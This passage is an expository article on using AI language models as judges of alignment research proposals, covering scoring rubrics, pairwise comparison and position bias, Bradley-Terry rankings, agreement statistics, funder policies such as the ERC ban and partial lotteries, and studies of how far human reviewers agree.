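# Using AI judges to select promising alignment research directions

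## How an AI system judges a research proposal

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects and under human control. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides this research into experiments, conceptual work on what researchers should aim for and how to measure it, and the direct work of making a particular system better aligned. Each kind begins with choosing a project, usually by selecting a research proposal, which is a short written plan that states a problem, a research question and a way to answer it. An AI judge is a language model that scores, compares or ranks these proposals.

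The choice of proposal matters because some are far more important or tractable than others. A poor initial direction can waste a lot of time and money, as Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) point out in *TASTE*, a test of AI judges on safety proposals.

### Who chooses, and why choosing has become the bottleneck

Laboratories, fellowships and funders make most of the decisions about which alignment research to pursue. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs a fellowship in which mentors pitch project ideas and fellows pick among them. Each project lasts four months and comes with about $15,000 a month for computing. The mentors' ideas are screened before the fellows choose. Baig and colleagues describe a meeting that ranked 74 proposals in its first round for the January 2026 cohort. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that funds research, received more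 than 800 applications for its Alignment Project. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, assessors cut these to 101 based on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed full proposals, and 60 won funding.

Some AI systems already choose their own research directions. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that propose ideas, run the experiments and try again, because, they say, the field has far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them. In November 2026, Fantl's *Dear autonomous researcher* reported runs of about 5,300 agents, each asked to find a research direction, to test whether a letter placed in their search results would steer them away from duplicating one another's projects.

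Generating research ideas now takes very little effort. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals written by six AI models with later human papers. For their own test, Baig and colleagues had a model write 80 proposals for each research question. AI graders and a curating agent, with some human feedback, narrowed these to three before the recruited researchers read any.

Testing an idea properly has not become as easy as generating one. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) describes full execution as the most trustworthy test but a resource-intensive one, since it requires implementation, experiments, analysis and expert review. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to automated research, reports that idea generation has the most tools and the fewest means of verification of any stage of creating research. These difficulties explain the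 interest in a judge that can sort proposals before anyone tests them.

### Scoring one proposal

The simplest AI judge reads one proposal and returns a score. Its prompt usually contains a role ("you are an experienced research mentor"), a rubric, the text of the proposal and a format for the answer. The rubric gives a concrete description of each score. In the rubric Baig and colleagues used, a 1 is a typical language-model idea, a 3 is something a junior research fellow might suggest over lunch, and a 5 is the work of an experienced full-time alignment researcher. The model writes a paragraph of reasoning, then gives a score to two decimal places.

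A rubric can also have the judge rate different qualities of an idea separately. The reviewing agent in *Agon* (2026), an automated research system, rates an idea's likelihood of success and its impact on separate axes before setting a priority. The system's designers had noticed that AI reviewers tend to favour safe ideas with modest returns and to drop long shots too early.

Single scores are less useful in practice because they bunch together. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites earlier work in which an AI judge's scores for papers were mostly 6 and 7. If forty proposals receive only two different scores, those scores give a funder little help in choosing ten to fund.

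### Comparing two proposals

The usual alternative is pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two proposals and picks the better one. Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, tried this on requests for experiment time at a neutron source at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Their prompt told the model to act as an expert reviewer and gave it two full proposals. The model had to summarise each one, compare them and explain which was better before naming a winner or declaring a tie. Baig and colleagues instead asked for the probability that the first proposal was better, which also shows how close the model judged the two to be.

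An AI judge does not assess papers better by comparing them than by scoring each one separately. When *Comparative Evaluation* tested both methods against human scores, comparison did better only because the separate scores were not aligned with the human scale. The advantage disappeared once the researchers corrected for this. Both methods ranked the papers about equally well.

Comparing proposals also introduces position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a proposal because of where it appears in the prompt. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured this bias on 1,120 pairs of answers to general questions by swapping the order of each pair and counting how often the verdict failed to reverse accordingly. The failure rate was 25% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen model and 76% for a small Llama model. These were light models even then, but stronger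 ones also show the bias. On alignment proposals, Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order changed some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

The standard remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and average the two answers. Suppose a judge gives proposal B a 90% chance of being better than D when B comes first, and a 40% chance when D comes first. The average is 65%, so B still wins, but by less than the first answer suggested. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) is stricter and counts an answer as correct only if the model gets it right in both orders.

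### Turning comparisons into a ranking

For example, a funder might have four proposals, A to D, and enough money for two. The four proposals form six pairs, so asking the judge about each pair in both orders takes twelve questions. The judge answers each question only by naming a winner.

| Pair | Winner, earlier letter shown first | Winner, order swapped | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | 1–1 |
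| A and C | A | A | 2–0 |
| A and D | A | A | 2–0 |
| B and C | B | B | 2–0 |
| B and D | B | D | 1–1 |
| C and D | C | C | 2–0 |

In two of the six pairs, the judge picked whichever proposal came first. Of all twelve questions, A won five, B four, C two and D one, so the funder backs A and B. The second column alone would have given the ranking A, B, C, D, while the third would have left A tied with B, and C tied with D.

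Counting wins is enough when the judge has compared every pair equally often. When it has seen only some of the pairs, a proposal may have a good record because it met weak opponents, and a statistical model has to correct for that. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ding and colleagues used. It assigns each proposal a strength s, and assumes that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

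A program finds the strengths by first setting them all equal. It then recalculates each one from the proposal's wins and the current strength of its opponents, rescales them to add up to 1, and repeats until the numbers settle. In the example they settle at about 0.60 for A, 0.29 for B, 0.08 for C and 0.04 for D. Under the model, the chance that A beats B in a further comparison is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.29), or about 67%, and the chance that A beats D is 94%.

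Comparing N proposals in pairs takes N(N−1)/2 comparisons, so the 74 proposals at the fellowship meeting would make 2,701 pairs and 800 applications would make 319,600. No panel of people could read that many. Ding and colleagues put the cost of one AI comparison at $0.0046 and of one human review at $54.90. At those prices, comparing every pair of 800 applications in both orders would cost about $2,900, while having one person review each application once would cost roughly $44,000.

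A judge can also make fewer comparisons by using a Swiss tournament, which pairs proposals with similar records, or Elo ratings, which update after every comparison. However, the same results in a different order produce different Elo ratings, as *Comparative Evaluation* notes. No formula helps much when there are too few comparisons. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) permits Bradley-Terry rankings only where items have, on average, at least three comparison partners.

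A judge's verdicts can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, so that any ranking contradicts at least one of them. A simple count of wins can also reflect length and formatting as much as quality, as *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) warns. In that paper's tests of fifteen judges, the preference for longer text was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones, so anyone using a judge has to check that particular judge for bias.

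### Measuring agreement

Testing an AI judge requires a gold label for each item, which is the verdict the test counts as correct. When the judge compares proposals in pairs, the usual statistic is percentage agreement, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same proposal as the gold label. When it ranks a whole set of proposals, the usual statistic is rank correlation, which runs from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical order).

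Suppose an expert ranks the four proposals C, A, B, D, where the judge had A, B, C, D. They disagree about C against A and C against B and agree on the other four pairs, which is 67% agreement. Spearman's rank correlation, the most common version, starts from how far each proposal moves between the two lists: one place for A, one for B, two for C and none for D. Squaring these and adding them gives 6. The formula is

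1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (N(N² − 1)),

which here is 1 − 36/60, or 0.4. Had the expert only swapped A and B, agreement would have been 83% and the correlation 0.8. With four items even that is weak evidence, since one random ordering in six does at least as well.

A judge that guesses at random scores about 50% on pairwise agreement, so a score of 60% is only a fifth of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. Scores also vary more by chance in small tests. Random guessing will usually score between 40% and 60% on 100 pairs, and between about 47% and 53% on 1,000 pairs. If each pair is shown in both orders and the judge must be right both times, independent random guesses score 25% on average, and a judge that always picks the first proposal scores zero.

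### Research taste, reliability and validity

All these tests try to measure research taste. The *Research Taste* page on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers use, defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses the term more broadly, to cover picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The part of research taste that matters for selecting proposals is the ability to tell, before the work is done, which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. Some programmes already test people for it. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that about 394 of some 600 late-stage applicants to the MATS safety fellowship took an exercise in evaluating a hypothetical research direction.

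Whether a score measures taste is a question of validity, which is easy to confuse with reliability. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if it tracks what it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) explains that random error harms reliability and systematic error harms validity. Asking a judge ten times and averaging the scores reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a judge that consistently rewards confident prose.

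*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge that never changes its verdict to a thermometer welded to one reading, which is perfectly consistent but useless. In the study, seven AI judges rated whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, before and after small edits. Some edits changed only the style, while others made the claim broader or firmer, and human annotators decided which way each of those edits pushed the correct verdict. When set to a similar level of steadiness, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the style edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the others. They were worse at detecting increases in firmness than in breadth. A judge like that could easily give a proposal the same score after "may reduce deception" was changed to "reliably reduces deception".

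### Four standards for a judge

Validity needs something to check against, and studies of AI judges differ most in what they choose.

The most direct standard is expert preference. Baig and colleagues take the gold label for each pair from one researcher who felt strongly confident after discussing the proposals with a colleague, while *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* takes a majority vote of experts. Experts can label any kind of proposal immediately, including conceptual work that no experiment could settle. But this standard can't detect blind spots that the judge shares with the experts. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that matching human judgments shows validity only if those judgments are themselves valid.

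Acceptance and citations reflect the judgement of a whole field. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and labelled them with the reviewers' scores for soundness. *TastyBench* uses how quickly a paper gathers citations, although its authors suspect this is a flawed proxy. Records like these also have a selection problem, which Ding and colleagues ran into when they used publications. The experiments in rejected proposals were never run, so nobody knows what results they would have produced.

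Experimental results test a judge more directly. Someone carries out the ideas, and the judge is right if it picked the one that worked. Jaffe and Sherburn distinguish this standard sharply from expert preference, and their own test has a model design experiments on a fixed problem and scores them by their results. This standard only covers ideas that can be tested with available resources and whose success can be measured numerically, so it suits a new training method better than a forecast of how future systems might fail.

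Funders of alignment research want to know whether a project will make advanced AI safer. Researchers have tested AI judges against expert preference, acceptance and citations, and experimental results, but nobody has tested one against contribution to safety. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) uses public benchmarks for failures such as deception because progress towards aligned AI is hard to measure directly. Many of the systems that the research is meant to make safe do not exist yet. Even when they do, crediting a project with a safer outcome will require knowing what would have happened without it.

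## Four views on letting AI choose research directions

Nobody can yet measure how much a proposal will contribute to safety, so funders and laboratories have to choose some other way. Some researchers want to train AI judges until they can stand in for experts. Many funders would rather have AI sift the applications and let people make the decisions, while others want to keep AI out of the judgement entirely. Advocates of lotteries doubt that either people or AI should rank good proposals against each other. Alignment researchers mainly disagree about whether to train judges or rely on people. The arguments for sifting and for lotteries come from funders of other kinds of research, who also receive too many applications.

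### Training AI judges to stand in for experts

The argument for training judges begins with the pace of AI development. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and Baig and colleagues warn that if this continues, new risks may emerge faster than people can deal with them. Researchers may then need to automate safety work to keep up. So far, automation has concentrated on fields such as mathematics and software, where a program can check the answer. Much safety research can't be checked this way, so an automated safety researcher would also need to be able to judge ideas.

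They write that a model that predicted expert judgements well could "substitute for researchers' feedback in real workflows". An agent with a hundred ideas could then get a verdict on each within minutes, instead of waiting for a senior researcher to read them. Even before any model passes a test of judgement, a laboratory can use the test to find out which training methods improve judgement. Baig and colleagues consider this the most immediate use of their own test. The best model they tested agreed with the gold labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human researchers.

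Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, argue that training can supply the missing judgement. They point out that good taste belongs mostly to very experienced researchers, and even they know only a few fields well. They borrow from the philosopher David Hume the idea that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. They treat citations as the record of that verdict in science. Citations also provide far more labels than any panel could. From 2.1 million papers, they built about 720,000 pairs, each with two papers from the same field and year, one cited many more times than the other.

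Their judge reads the titles and abstracts of both papers, reasons about them and picks one. During training it receives a reward of 1 for choosing the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. Training raised one mid-sized model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, counting an answer as correct only if the judge chose the right paper in both presentation orders. GPT-5.4, a strong general model without this training, scored 81.6%. The trained judge did just as well on papers from 2025, which came out after those in its training data. A version trained only on computer science also improved in physics, from 64.4% to 70.9%, so it had learned more than what is popular in computer science.

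Tong and colleagues then used a smaller judge of the same kind to train a second model to propose ideas. The second model writes several follow-up ideas for a paper, the judge compares every pair, and each idea earns a reward equal to the share of its comparisons that it wins:

reward = wins / (number of ideas − 1).

With eight ideas, one that beats five of the other seven scores 5/7, or about 0.71. A panel of three other AI models preferred the larger model's ideas after this training to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. The figure was already 73% when Tong and colleagues used an untrained model as the judge, so learning from citations accounts for only part of the gain. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so only other AI models have judged their quality.

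The harder objection is to using citations as the standard, since a paper can gather them without making any AI system safer. Tong and colleagues also acknowledge that some influential work goes largely uncited at first. They conclude that systems like theirs should assist human judgement in evaluating science, not replace it. Baig and colleagues are more ambitious about AI's role, but their evidence suggests that current models are not ready.

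### Letting AI sift while people decide

Many funders want AI mainly to save time. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social projects, reports in *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* that an AI tool halved the time it spent on first-round screening. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings together the UK's public research councils, plans to test AI on past applications while keeping "expert human judgement at the heart of every decision".

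The reason for this division of labour is that some choices are much easier than others. Noticing that an application is incoherent or off-topic takes less skill than choosing between two strong ones, so a judge that is poor at choosing may still be good enough to screen. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) tested six fairly small models on 2,267 UK grant applications. The best model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the average reviewer score and 0.17 with the average panel score. Yusuf considers these correlations too weak for the model to replace experts on a final panel, but possibly enough for it to pick out the weakest applications or replace one reviewer among several.

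Some funders are more confident. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* reports that AI supported decisions comparable to those of its human reviewers, at a tenth of the cost and four months earlier in the process. AI can also help without judging ideas. According to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*, Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon suggest using it to shortlist applicants whose track record matches what they write about themselves.

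Faster sifting saves reviewers' time, but it does not increase funding, so just as many applicants are rejected. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, attributes UKRI's low success rates both to AI making applications easier to write and to tighter budgets.

It is also unclear what "people decide" means when AI does the rejecting. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that CRANE, a cybersecurity research network that UKRI supports, had used AI to reject half the proposals in a funding call before anyone read them. People would choose the winners only from the proposals the AI had left. Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that CRANE promised to review all the applications again after academics protested. MIT Solve's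 tool avoids the most obvious form of this problem by passing uncertain cases to staff, as MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* explains.

AI advice can influence the decision even when a person reads every proposal. Researchers working with MIT Solve found that AI assistance brought reviewers' evaluations closer to those of experts and helped novices most. They also warned that a persuasive AI explanation could lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas with high potential. That would be a serious mistake in alignment research, where an important problem may sound strange at first.

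### Keeping the judgement human

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds academic research for the European Union, has one of the clearest rules against using AI in this way. The ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (23 March 2026) bars reviewers from delegating the evaluation and requires them to keep proposals confidential. Asking an AI system to understand or evaluate a proposal counts as delegation.

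The ban covers more than scoring. Reviewers may not use AI to summarise a proposal so they can avoid reading it in full, to assess its methods or novelty, or to write a first draft of a review, even if they revise the draft afterwards. They also may not ask AI whether a finished review has missed something important, because deciding what is important is part of the reviewer's job. Running the model on a private computer protects confidentiality, but these uses are still banned. Reviewers may use AI to look up a proposal's topic, or to translate and polish their own words, as long as they do not share the proposal or ask for new arguments.

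When it announced the rule, the ERC (2026) said that it wanted to protect the integrity of peer review and that reviewers remain fully responsible for their assessments. On this view, someone who signs a machine's verdict has not exercised the judgement they are responsible for. The ERC does not base the rule on how well AI performs, so using an AI judge would break it even if the judge always agreed with experts.

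This makes the ERC's position hard to refute with test results, but also of little help to someone who only wants the best research to win. The ERC's strictness about advice has some practical support. If a persuasive explanation can change a reviewer's mind, as MIT Solve's partners feared, the judgement may not be human even when a human is in charge. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use* (2026) takes a milder approach to EU funding, asking the European Commission to keep better records when outside evaluators use AI.

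Other critics do object to AI's performance. For *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, Verma (2026) asked six OpenAI models to review 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four accepted nearly all the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter. These models are now old, and Verma gave them no target acceptance rate. A lenient judge may still rank papers sensibly. Verma's results are a good reason not to let such a model decide what passes a fixed bar, but they do not show that it would fail at comparing proposals.

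*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) makes the case for human judgement in alignment research specifically. It starts from five properties that make a task easier to automate: results that are easy to check, a clear specification, fast feedback, plenty of training data and few fields to combine. These properties tend to occur together, so Africa sorts alignment work into four categories.

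| Kind of work | Example | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specified technical execution | Running a set of standard tests on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6–12 months |
| Open-ended technical work in one field | Designing a new test for flattery | Empirical work could be automated by mid-2027, with theory probably slower |
| Formalisation | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | Perhaps twice as fast with AI help, but no step change within 18 months |
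| Strategic judgement | Deciding whether a research direction is worth pursuing | Probably the last to be automated |

Choosing a direction lacks most of the properties on Africa's list. It requires technical, philosophical and institutional knowledge, and it may take years to learn whether the choice was right. In Africa's example, AI can suggest twenty ways to make a vague concern precise, but a person still has to recognise the one that captures what matters.

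Africa concludes that if AI makes experiments cheap, the people who decide which experiments to run become more valuable, so funders should back researchers with good taste and stop paying for extra people to implement ideas. Baig and colleagues also think automation still lacks research judgement. They hope to train it into models, whereas Africa would hire more people who have it.

Africa admits that the evidence is thin. For strategic judgement, it is mostly that even people who expected AI to automate experiments had not claimed that it could also make strategic judgements, which is weak evidence in a field that moves so quickly. Africa also lists developments that would undermine the forecast. Researchers might find better ways to check claims about alignment, which would turn some matters of judgement into matters of fact. Taste might turn out to be ordinary reasoning combined with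 a large search, in which case models could acquire it suddenly. Strategic judgement would also matter less if, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests, independent lines of evidence could verify the case that a system is safe.

With low confidence, Africa recommended testing how well models rate research directions. Baig and colleagues published such a test for individual proposals in August 2026, just over five months later. In November, *IdeaTaste* examined the related skill of proposing research. It found that AI-written proposals used the same tasks and methods as later human papers but rarely matched their concrete approaches. In blind reviews, experts rated the AI proposals furthest behind the human papers on their chances of success. These results fit Africa's doubts about formalisation, since the models had trouble turning a general direction into a specific plan. They are weaker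 evidence about strategic judgement, because predicting where a field will go is different from deciding where it should go.

### Drawing lots and spreading the bets

A partial lottery chooses some proposals at random instead of by rank. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) describes the usual design, in which reviewers sort proposals into three groups. The funder accepts the top group, rejects the bottom group and draws lots within the middle group, giving each proposal there the same chance.

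The main argument for a lottery is that reviewers cannot reliably separate proposals of similar quality. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) reports that agreement between reviewers is low, particularly for proposals close to the funding line. Luck already affects those decisions, so a lottery makes its role explicit and saves panels hours of debate over tiny differences. Supporters also expect lotteries to reduce favouritism and to help risky projects, which cautious panels tend to turn down. Rees argues in *Times Higher Education* that now that AI can polish any application, panels can no longer credibly claim to separate excellent ideas from merely good ones.

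Applicants' time matters too. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) treats grant applications as a contest in which people put in more effort when the prize is larger or scarcer. If there are more good projects than grants, much of that effort goes into beating other good projects and does nothing for science. The model therefore supports screening out weak projects and choosing among the rest by lottery, without trying to rank them. At the time, nobody had compared the efficiency of lotteries and ordinary competitions in practice. The argument is also much weaker when AI writes the proposals, since applicants then have little effort to save, though reviewers' time remains a problem.

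The Swiss National Science Foundation decides which proposals enter the lottery using Heyard and colleagues' statistical model, which estimates each proposal's rank and gives a range for the uncertainty. Suppose there is enough money for 30 of 100 proposals. A proposal that probably ranks between 5th and 18th gets a grant, and one between 45th and 70th does not. A proposal that could rank anywhere from 20th to 41st enters the lottery, because the reviews cannot show whether it belongs in the top 30. The same method would work with an AI judge's scores, provided that the ranges reflected the judge's consistent biases as well as its random errors.

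Lotteries also have faults. Some funders draw lots among all the proposals above a minimum standard, without first accepting the best. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a clearly stronger proposal can then lose to a weaker one. It lists the ERC, which forbids its reviewers to delegate judgement to AI, among the funders that have used this system. In the three-group design, a small change in one proposal's score can sharply change several proposals' chances. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* gives the example of two proposals competing for one remaining grant. If a slightly higher score lifts a third proposal into the draw, its chance jumps from zero to a third, while the others' chances fall from a half to a third. The paper proposes letting a proposal's chances rise gradually with its score.

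Since 2022, the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has been trialling a lottery for its £10,000 Small Research Grants among applicants who pass a quality bar. Swain (2022) announced the trial in *The British Academy is trialling a new, fairer method* and cited the burden on applicants and assessors as a reason for the change. According to the Academy, applications then rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100, and about 60% of applicants passed the bar. A round of that size would put roughly 660 proposals into the draw. The lottery may have spared assessors some fine distinctions, but it left them with many more applications to check against the bar.

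The clearest change has been in who takes part. The British Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reported early signs of more diversity among winners and their institutions. In Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), the Academy's chief executive said that by January 2025 many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning, and that rejected applicants seemed to accept the outcome more readily. These are real benefits, but they concern access and fairness. To know whether the lottery picks better or worse research than a panel, the Academy would have to compare the projects' results.

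Funding a deliberate spread of directions also avoids relying on a fine ranking. In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) compare two projects on AI-driven news systems. One studies a widely used English-language system and already has data. The other concerns a language with few speakers, and the researcher would have to spend the first year collecting data. A panel could reasonably judge the English project more feasible every time, so projects on the smaller language would never get the data they need to compete.

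The same could happen in alignment research. Public tests and earlier results can support a proposal to reduce a well-known failure, but not one about a failure that nobody can yet measure. Ranking proposals one at a time therefore favours work on well-known failures, however good the judge is. Trattner and LaRosa suggest small preparation grants, which funders would award according to how much uncertainty the work would resolve. They also cite a Dutch study of early-career researchers whose review scores were almost identical but fell on either side of a funding cut-off. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers. Small errors near the cut-off can therefore shape a field for a long time.

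### Where the views part

How often experts agree matters to all sides. If two experienced researchers usually prefer different proposals, a judge trained on their preferences will learn mostly noise, and letting either of them choose will be effectively random. If they usually agree, the remaining question is whether AI judges can match them on alignment proposals and in other fields. Africa did not expect AI to take over much of this judgement before late 2027.

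Experts can also agree and be wrong, so a more demanding test is whether a judge can predict which ideas will work once someone tries them. If AI did this better than people, the ERC's rule of keeping the judgement human would mean funding worse research.

Sifting out weak proposals takes a less capable judge than picking the best ones. An AI that cannot choose between two strong proposals may still recognise a hopeless one, though it must also avoid rejecting the most unusual ideas. Sifting matters to supporters of lotteries too, because someone has to decide which proposals are good enough to enter the draw.

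Even an accurate AI judge could harm a field if every funder used it. Human panels often disagree, which frustrates applicants but means that one panel may fund an idea another rejected. If all funders relied on the same AI judge, an idea it undervalued might not get funded at all.

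## How far human reviewers agree with one another

Many tests of AI judges treat human verdicts as the right answers, so their results depend on how much people agree. Researchers have studied agreement between reviewers for decades, mostly by having different people assess the same grant applications or conference papers.

### Two panels, the same work

In 1981, Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon published an experiment on proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). They took 25 funded and 25 rejected proposals from each of three fields: chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. About four new reviewers rated each proposal. The researchers then ranked the proposals in each field twice, once by the original reviewers' average ratings and once by the new reviewers'. A quarter of the proposals fell in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other.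 If the rankings had been unrelated, half would have done so, and the researchers concluded that a proposal's fate was roughly half luck.

Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, considered "half luck" an exaggeration. The old and new average ratings correlated at 0.60 to 0.66, and counting how many proposals crossed the halfway line adds no information. NSF staff also read the reviewers' comments and used their own judgement, so a different rating did not necessarily mean a different decision. With more reviewers per proposal, the two averages would have been closer. "Half luck" therefore describes panels of about four reviewers, not peer review in general, although few funders can afford much larger panels.

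NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice run a similar experiment with finished papers instead of proposals. In 2014, two committees separately reviewed the same 166 papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

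| Experiment | Items reviewed twice | Split decisions | Splits expected from random decisions | Share of the way from random to perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF proposals, 1981 | 150 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| NeurIPS papers, 2014 | 166 | 26% | 37.5% | 31% |
| NeurIPS papers, 2021 | 882 | 23% | 35% | 35% |

The three experiments had similar rates of split decisions, but the NSF reviewers agreed more relative to chance. NeurIPS accepts only about a quarter of its papers, so even two committees deciding at random would agree on most of them, because each would reject about three quarters.

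Agreement was weakest on which papers were best. When the two committees in 2021 chose papers for a talk or a "spotlight", one picked 29 of the duplicated papers and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. That is 8% of the way from random to perfect agreement. The low overlap may partly reflect that these choices also depend on what will interest a broad audience, but a funder that can support only a few projects out of hundreds faces a similar choice.

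Reviewers seem to agree much more about weak work than strong work, but some of that difference arises because most submissions are rejected. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the top ones. The NeurIPS results show a similar gap. In 2021, when one committee rejected a paper, the other also rejected it 85% of the time, but when one accepted a paper, the other accepted it only 49% of the time. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have given 77% agreement on rejections and 23% on acceptances. Both NeurIPS figures are about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement, so the gap between them does not show that the committees were better at recognising weak papers.

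### How reliable one reviewer is

A test of an AI judge may take each of its gold labels from one person rather than from a committee that combines several opinions. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. Individual reviewers of the same application did not agree about its quality, either in their scores or in their written comments. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

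Discussion can lead reviewers on a panel to agree on a view that other panels do not share. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Labels produced through discussion, such as those of Baig and colleagues, can therefore look more reliable than they are.

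A much larger study came out in September 2026. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, started with 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. For a single review it was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging several reviews makes the result more reliable. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

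kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

At the Research Council of Norway, agreement between reviewers (r) was 0.23. At that level, the average of four reviews would have a reliability of 0.54, and it would take eleven reviews to reach 0.75, the usual threshold for "good". The other funders would need between eight and fourteen reviews to reach the same threshold.

Some studies find more agreement. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, report that expert reviewers for an EU research scheme gave very similar scores, perhaps partly because the applications were generally strong. But reviewers can give similar scores without agreeing about which applications are better. Among the Norwegian funders, reviewers' scores for the same application were closest at the Foundation Dam, yet its reviews were the least reliable. Most of Dam's applications received similar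 scores, so reviewers had little difference between applications to agree on.

Some reviewers are also harsher than others. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) quotes one of the NIH researchers as saying that each reviewer scored consistently, but that different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. If that were the main problem, pairwise comparison would solve it, since a harsh reviewer and a lenient one can still prefer the same proposal.

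The larger datasets suggest that harshness explains only a little of the disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that removing every reviewer's habitual harshness or leniency would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%. Cortes and Lawrence split each NeurIPS score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper.

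Reviewers' shared opinion of each paper contributed a variance of 1.28 to the scores, differences in leniency contributed 0.24, and opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share contributed 1.27. After correcting for leniency, these unshared opinions accounted for about half of the remaining variation. Comparing papers in pairs would not remove this kind of disagreement.

Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. This may be because specialists notice more debatable points, or because funders give them more complex applications. Reviewers who had to examine an application in depth disagreed about 6% less, so more time per proposal may make labels slightly more consistent.

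### The same reviewer, three weeks later

People also disagree with their own earlier verdicts. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven ideas on each of two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas each time came from an AI system, and the seventh, a summary of a recent paper close to the researcher's own field, was the same both times. The researchers did not know that an idea would be repeated.

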